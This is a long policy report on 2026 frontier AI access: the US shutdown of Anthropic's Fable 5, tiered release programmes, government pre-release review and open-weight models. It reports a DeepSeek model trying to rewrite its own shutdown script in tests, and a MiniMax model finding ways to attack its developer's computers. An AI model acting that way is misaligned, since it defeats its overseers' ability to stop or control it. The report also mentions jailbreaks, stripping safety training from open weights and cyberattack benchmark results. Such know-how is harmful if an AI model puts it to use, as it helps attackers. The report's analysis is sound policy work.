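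Treating use as an export is much harder to justify. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. BIS still has those opinions on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought the Commerce Department did not yet have that power.

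The government could reply that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests this could apply to answers containing information needed for, say, equipment used in cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any type of answer.

The other reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use into an export. It points out that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as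 a deemed export.

The weights fit export law far better, because anyone who has them has the model. But a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers, and Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public before treating the models as an emerging technology. They understood the Act to require this consultation (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard. Kessler told the House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and that no rule required them to.

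### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The company is based in San José, California, and makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada, so it would have lost part of its access even if Anthropic had been able to let Americans back in. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asked the judge to cancel the order, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

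Legion called Fable integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That is a strong claim, since the model had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion's legal arguments were more persuasive. It questioned whether remote use was an export, and it invoked the principle that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance. Rasser explains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that this principle was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion also argued that a law protecting "informational materials" covered the models, an argument similar to Daniel Bernstein's in the 1990s that encryption code was speech.

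Legion dropped the case after Fable returned, before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". In the earlier encryption case, the government likewise changed the rules before Bernstein's appeal could reach a final decision.

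Anthropic had good reason to negotiate rather than sue. It had sued the Pentagon in March, and Lin didn't rule until late August, eight weeks after Fable's return. When reporters asked about Legion's case, the company thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Because Anthropic settled, the department's claim to control the use of hosted models remains untested. An executive order of 2 June had invited companies to share their models with the government voluntarily before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't.

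### What brought Fable back

Officially, Fable 5 returned because of the new filter, and the order of events supports this. The day after the shutdown, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Anthropic fixed it, and the restriction ended. But the filter does not explain the return of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable and for which the government relied on choosing the users. And if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the filter removed very little danger. It may have mattered mostly because it gave officials the remedy they had publicly demanded.

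Anthropic also made promises. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned its commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". When Fable returned, the company listed four undertakings:

- It will let government testers examine important new models, and their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
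- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been working with government testers for almost two years. It had also wanted common rules, and days before the order Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous. But the government gained earlier access to future models and more influence over when the public gets them.

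Organised users probably had little to do with Fable's return. The public had used the model for three days, too short a time to build habits around it, and could go back to Opus 4.8. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, had used that model for more than a year. The security specialists who objected had a better argument, that the order hindered people who find and repair flaws. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 included companies that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which fits this argument, but the government could easily have chosen the same companies without hearing it.

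Commercial and national interests help explain the speed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered this. Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement too, because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. Announcing Fable's return, Lutnick said the work with Anthropic would strengthen "America's leadership in AI" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

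The most likely explanation is that the government and Anthropic struck a bargain. The government wanted a repair and closer cooperation, Anthropic needed its best product back, and both had reasons to hurry. But the evidence comes mostly from their own letters and announcements, and both had an interest in making the settlement look like a success. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

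A more limited response might have kept the model available to the public. Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an agency that could check an urgent claim within 72 hours and choose a proportionate remedy. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring. Rasser acknowledges that companies might gain too much influence over such an agency, but argues that they already had too much influence in June, when one company's private report set off the shutdown of another's product. CAISI, the obvious starting point for such an agency, has only about 30 staff. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

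### Allies and the case for domestic AI

Lutnick's order made no exception for allies. The British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch, lost access while it was still evaluating the models. When public access to Fable resumed worldwide, Anthropic was still asking the American government to let more of its foreign partners use Mythos 5 to defend their systems.

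Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that the US government would sell advanced AI chips to China but keep the best American models from Britain. R Street called the order an effective advertisement for other countries to develop their own AI. Rasser wrote in July that many allies were already trying to depend less on American technology, and that Chinese models were cheaper and not far behind. But Rasser names no government or company that changed its plans because of the order. The three-week interruption may have strengthened the existing argument for depending less on American technology, but it may not have changed many budgets.

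Europe decided to build Galileo when it only feared losing GPS. The United States actually cut its allies off from Fable, so they have a stronger reason to want an alternative. But an alternative to Fable is also harder to build. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could just afford to match the leaders today would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years. A navigation system needs new satellites from time to time, but its costs don't grow nearly that fast.

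Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries against trying to train frontier models alone. They recommend running models on computers within their own borders, keeping open-weight models in reserve, sharing the cost with neighbours and negotiating guarantees of access with the countries that make the best models. They also note that most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings, so for now a country gains more from keeping its software up to date than from owning a frontier model. A guarantee would be the cheapest protection against another shutdown like the one in June, when Lutnick took one afternoon to cut off every ally at once, but its value would depend on whether the American government felt bound by it in an emergency.

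## Frontier models released first to approved users

People had been using Fable 5 for three days when the government's order ended their access. More often, a developer gives its strongest model to approved users first, while everyone else waits or gets a less capable version. Developers chose the approved users themselves until June 2026, when the US government began to help choose them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

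On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

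A criminal with the same model could have found the same flaws before anyone repaired them. Anthropic therefore gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A small security consultancy would have had little chance of qualifying, although volunteers who maintain free software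 could apply through a separate programme.

### Programmes that take applications

OpenAI gave access to many more people. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals. In April it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)). Members get versions of ordinary models that refuse fewer security questions. Those who can also show that they defend computer systems may apply for higher tiers. The highest tiers include GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can check a program for malware without its source code. OpenAI may limit access for customers who do not let it store their requests, because it cannot see how they use the models. Government agencies go through the same vetting as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five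 Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

Anthropic later moved closer to this approach. In October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and it runs a similar one for biologists.

| Programme | Who can join | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that Anthropic selects because so many people depend on their software | Mythos Preview and its successors |
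| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | People who verify their identity, and approved security teams | Fewer refusals, and special cyber models in the highest tiers |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security teams that apply | Less filtering of security work, in three tiers |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life scientists who apply | Advanced biology capabilities |

The public usually gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, even though this diverted some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

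How much people lose by using the public model depends on their work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a test of scientific research, the latest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6 per cent and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3 per cent. A novelist or an accountant would probably never notice a difference between the two, but Fable's safeguards would interfere with a security researcher's daily work.

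Price has become a smaller barrier to access than approval. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third as much.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump's second administration began by scrapping Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of frontier models (Semafor, *White House limits OpenAI model release*), but Mythos helped change that policy. By early May the White House was considering an executive order on early government access, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In late May the White House invited technology executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

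The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
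3. The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before partners get access, though some news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. A developer with a model ready on 1 March could give it to the government until 31 March, to partners for April and May, and to the public in June.

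The length of the review was contentious. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order rules out using the review process to require licences for AI models. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, observes that the order built a substantial government apparatus for something companies were free to ignore.

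### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to recall Fable. Only about 20 customers could use it at first, and OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states that the company limited the release at the government's request and had "shared" with officials which customers were participating, which could mean only that it sent them a list. But Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term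 default.

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers answered its questions in Washington (Quartz, 2026). The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the date announced in Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). Approved customers had received it 13 days earlier.

### Reports that officials were choosing the users

On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Under a programme called Gold Eagle, the companies would need the government's agreement before bringing partners into a launch. The requirement would cover both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for organisations that defend important systems.

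A White House official denied it, telling reporters that any cooperation was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026).

The denial is accurate about the June order, which gives officials no power to approve anyone, but it is less convincing about how GPT-5.6 was released. The Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's best product in an afternoon, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. However, the CNBC report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published an example of a partner whom officials rejected. Anthropic's later programmes also take applications directly, so the companies still do at least some of the vetting.

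### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August and presented it to leading AI companies the next day. It had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

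Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are among the most advanced and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and several officials, rather than one agency, will review them. During the review, even the developer's employees may have limited access. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models.

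In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further agreement with the White House. It commits them to internal controls and independent audits, and its backers called it "morally binding" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Company boards are to oversee these measures (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

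As of December 2026, federal review before release is still voluntary. By its own terms, the June order gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a company that officials leave off a list of partners cannot use the order to challenge that decision.

### Later releases

On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability it calls Critical (OpenAI, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that members of Daybreak received it first, along with $1 billion in credits, and that OpenAI planned to bring it to ChatGPT over the following days. The public version refuses to write demonstrations of attacks, but vetted members can still obtain them.

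By December the public could also use its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic still reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations.

The public now waits much less time for frontier models. Sixty-three days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the first public model of the same class. The wait was 13 days for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI planned a wait of a few days for GPT-6 Astra. But approved users can still do things with these models that the public can't. Companies now rely less on delaying releases and more on permanently withholding certain abilities from people they have not vetted.

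### Whether a head start helps defenders

The best argument for releasing a model to selected users first is that software flaws need fixing before attackers can find them. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was reasonable because the industry needed time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

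Anthropic reported in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best tools, while Glasswing had reached about 200.

The defenders' head start was also short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, but Axios had already reported on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by the end of June two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. Defenders may therefore have had less than three months, which is enough time to repair a web browser that updates itself but probably not enough for a hospital to replace old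 equipment.

The same argument is weaker for GPT-5.6, because 20 customers could not repair much in 13 days. That delay makes more sense as time for the government to test the model.

### Who should choose

Tiered access gives power to whoever chooses the approved users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the developers as a new centre of power in the security industry. For example, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among Glasswing's first partners and gained early use of a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy.

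OpenAI itself made a version of this objection in April, when it wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend instead on clear criteria and identity checks. This works well for the lower tiers, where identity checks can be automated. But someone still had to choose the limited group of vetted organisations that first received its most permissive models.

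An elected government could claim a better right than a private company to choose who gets access first. Officials know about secret threats, can compare the needs of power stations and banks, and do not sell security software. Voters can also remove a government. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, told Axios that government involvement was important as long as officials balanced safety with broad access.

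The main fear about government selection is that officials will reward friends and punish critics, and the Pentagon's earlier treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. When the administration limited the release of GPT-5.6, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." No evidence has emerged that politics influenced the choice of the 20 customers, but outsiders cannot check while the customers' names and the selection criteria are secret.

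Some of Trump's allies opposed the restrictions for a different reason. David Sacks warned that holding back American models put the country's lead over China at risk. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, argued that constant competition between developers had driven recent progress. If each new American model had to wait for officials while Chinese models did not, that competition would slow only among American developers.

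### Demands for a process set by law

Many people who disagree about how strict the rules should be would still prefer to have them published. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill with Republican support that would give a civilian agency oversight of frontier models. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the companies can read them.

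*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that access tiers can be sensible but criticises how accountability is handled: who sets the tiers, on what criteria, and what an excluded user can do about it. It compares the June order with the European Union's AI Act. Both let officials demand access to models, but the European powers are set out in published law, while the American threshold is classified. RUSI adds that without a common standard, companies have to bargain with the government one at a time, which makes it harder for any of them to refuse.

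Publishing everything would carry risks. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that developers might train their models to do well on known tests without making them safer. A detailed public test of attack skills could also help attackers. But a law could make the procedure, the time limits and the right of appeal public while keeping the test questions secret.

Adam Thierer of R Street called the administration's approach a "de facto licensing regime" and worried that it could become more burdensome than President Biden's rules. A statute might end the secrecy but also make the licensing permanent, as Congress did with explosives in 1970.

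### Proposals to slow development

In the second half of 2026, the debate over who should get new models widened to include how quickly companies should build them. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July that asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

In November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would make frontier developers assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators to their offices (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The government could block training it considered too dangerous. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

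The waiting period applies to a company's use of its own model, so customers might not notice it directly. Compulsory testing would probably affect them more, since a company would be unwise to launch a product before seeing the results. Unlike the GPT-5.6 preview, though, the testing would have a legal basis.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing established companies of wanting rules that they can afford to follow and newer rivals cannot. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. These competitors may agree because they see the same danger, but they would probably also agree if the rules suited all the leading companies.

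On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

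Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI but criticised this measure four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. Kaplan also argued that it would encourage companies to improve models by reinforcement learning, training by trial and error whose effects perplexity captures poorly.

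Limiting what models can do would treat people more equally than tiered access does, because approved users could not get a stronger model either. It would also deny everyone the benefits of a stronger model, including the defenders Glasswing was meant to help.

### Voters and the new Congress

Public opinion favours caution, according to an AP-NORC survey published a few weeks before the November midterm elections and reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). But people who want slower development may not want to lose a product they already use, and few voters are likely to have a view on who should get Mythos.

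Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Laws on those subjects could restrict some users, especially children, without affecting most adults' access to frontier models. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. It found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well.

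The pressure to keep access open comes mostly from investors, software companies and security professionals. They are few, but they have a lot to lose and can reach officials directly. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told reporters in June that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. More people want slower development, but they are less directly affected, although organised campaign groups and some of the developers now support them.

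Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

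## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Anthropic can withhold some of Mythos 5.2's abilities from the public because it does not release the model's weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control once people download them. Chinese companies now publish models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

### What governments and developers can still cut off

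Downloaded weights keep working without the developer or an internet connection, as copies of encryption software did in the 1990s. A court could order the developer to delete its copy, but nobody would know who held the other copies.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most safeguards stay on the developer's servers, including the filters that check requests and the ability to ban a user. The only safeguard in the published file is the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests, and users can train that away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites British government research showing that this takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes.

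Governments and companies can still make a published model harder to get, run or sell:

| What they can cut off | Who can do it | What existing users keep |
|---|---|---|
| The next version | The developer, or a government with authority over it | Every version already published |
| Downloads | Sites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face | Their own copies, which they can pass on |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, chip sellers and the governments that regulate them | Whatever runs on their own machines |
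| Commercial use | Developers enforcing a licence, or governments regulating companies | Private use that nobody notices |
| Updates | The developer | A model that gradually falls behind |

Computing power is the most effective of these control points for the largest models. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Beijing-based Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run its Kimi K3. Few organisations own that many, so most people use K3 through a cloud company that can cut them off. Access to smaller models is easier to keep, but they are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that can run on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a general index of ability, and the best that can run on a single chip scored 23 points below.

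Developers can also limit commercial use through their licences. Moonshot published K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, while DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A licence restrains companies that the developer can find and sue, but a criminal would ignore it.

### From GPT-2 to the AI Action Plan

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so further delay would have achieved little.

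OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. It explained in 2020 that selling access would pay for research and that the model was too large for most people to run. Its only safety reason was that it could respond to misuse more easily.

In February 2023, Meta tried tiered access by offering the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files publicly. Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading them, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for businesses as well as researchers.

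The US government first tried to control weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. A Commerce Department rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted open weights. The department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and no open model had yet been trained with that many calculations. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. This exemption resembles the foreign-availability test for satellite images, since guarding a file achieves little if anyone can download a better one.

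Under the rule, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but it could publish them to the whole world without one. This exemption made sense only while no company wanted to publish a model powerful enough to worry the government.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before the deadline, that it would rescind it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models and wider access to computing power, and called for stricter enforcement of controls on chips. The government had chosen to restrict the chips Chinese developers could use for training, but not published models.

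### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

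The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given details of a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32 per cent, while the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. The most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

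In the second test, the model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, K3 to step 17 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

Even one success showed that a model about to become public could take over a small, badly defended network without human help. But the simulation was easier than a real attack. The testers gave the model its first foothold in the network and deliberately left a route through it. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

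The testers had disabled the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public uses those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An unvetted attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses. The assessment is better evidence of what the models can do than of how much each helps ordinary users. It also took place before K3's weights were released, so it could not measure what people might achieve by retraining K3 for hacking.

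### The gap in late 2026

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched, at cyberattacks, closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warned that open models might not match the much larger advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In a CFR interview, Chris McGuire interpreted the K3 assessment as showing a gap of about six months.

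Later evidence does not show the gap in cyber capabilities closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2. These measurements contradict the security evaluations reported in June that put Chinese systems level with the best American ones.

The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The comparison leaves out closed models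 that the public cannot use, so the most advanced developers are probably further ahead than it suggests.

Price matters as well as ability, because an attacker can afford many more attempts with a cheaper, weaker model. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Who still publishes their best models

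Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax, publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so they are not typical of all AI users.

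Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. OpenAI published two smaller models, gpt-oss, in 2025 but keeps its best ones hosted, and Anthropic hosts all of its Claude models. Meta was once the leading American advocate of open release, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because very powerful AI would raise new safety concerns.

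Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their weights private. Commey points out that hosted access protects subscription income and gives the provider data about how people use the model, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Publishing weights can also help a company commercially, by attracting outside developers or undercutting a rival's product. Companies behind the leaders have more to gain from this, which may partly explain why so many open models come from Chinese challengers.

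Some of these challengers are becoming more cautious. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for hosting a model and for releasing its weights (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). The policy has three tiers (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026)). DeepSeek assigns a tier in each of four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

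| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model but below the hosted frontier | Further risk analysis, strict precautions and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the hosted frontier | The same committee's approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's limits |

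DeepSeek will test models without its server filters, because people who download the weights won't have them. The research group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without filters and 12 per cent with them.

Like Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks, the L1 standard becomes more permissive whenever any company publishes a stronger model, so one careless release would make it easier for DeepSeek to approve the next. The ethics committee is also made up mostly of DeepSeek staff, and Liu questions whether such commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

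MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version of its new M4 model and offers them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). In the company's own tests, M4 had broken published encryption methods and found ways to attack MiniMax's computers. If outsiders can train the missing capabilities back in, this tiered access will be weaker than Anthropic's.

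### American restrictions

In 2025 the Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists them:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect require Americans to get a licence to use their models.
- Security agencies could publish a warning about the models.
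- An executive order could let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- New rules could treat the models as a threat to American supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when K3 revived interest in a ban. American businesses had begun to rely on Chinese models because they were cheap, and TechRadar predicted a backlash from these businesses if the government blacklisted DeepSeek.

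Defenders of open models organised quickly. The Decoder reported that Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, launched an alliance for open security tools that grew to more than 230 members. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. OpenAI said both open and closed models had a role.

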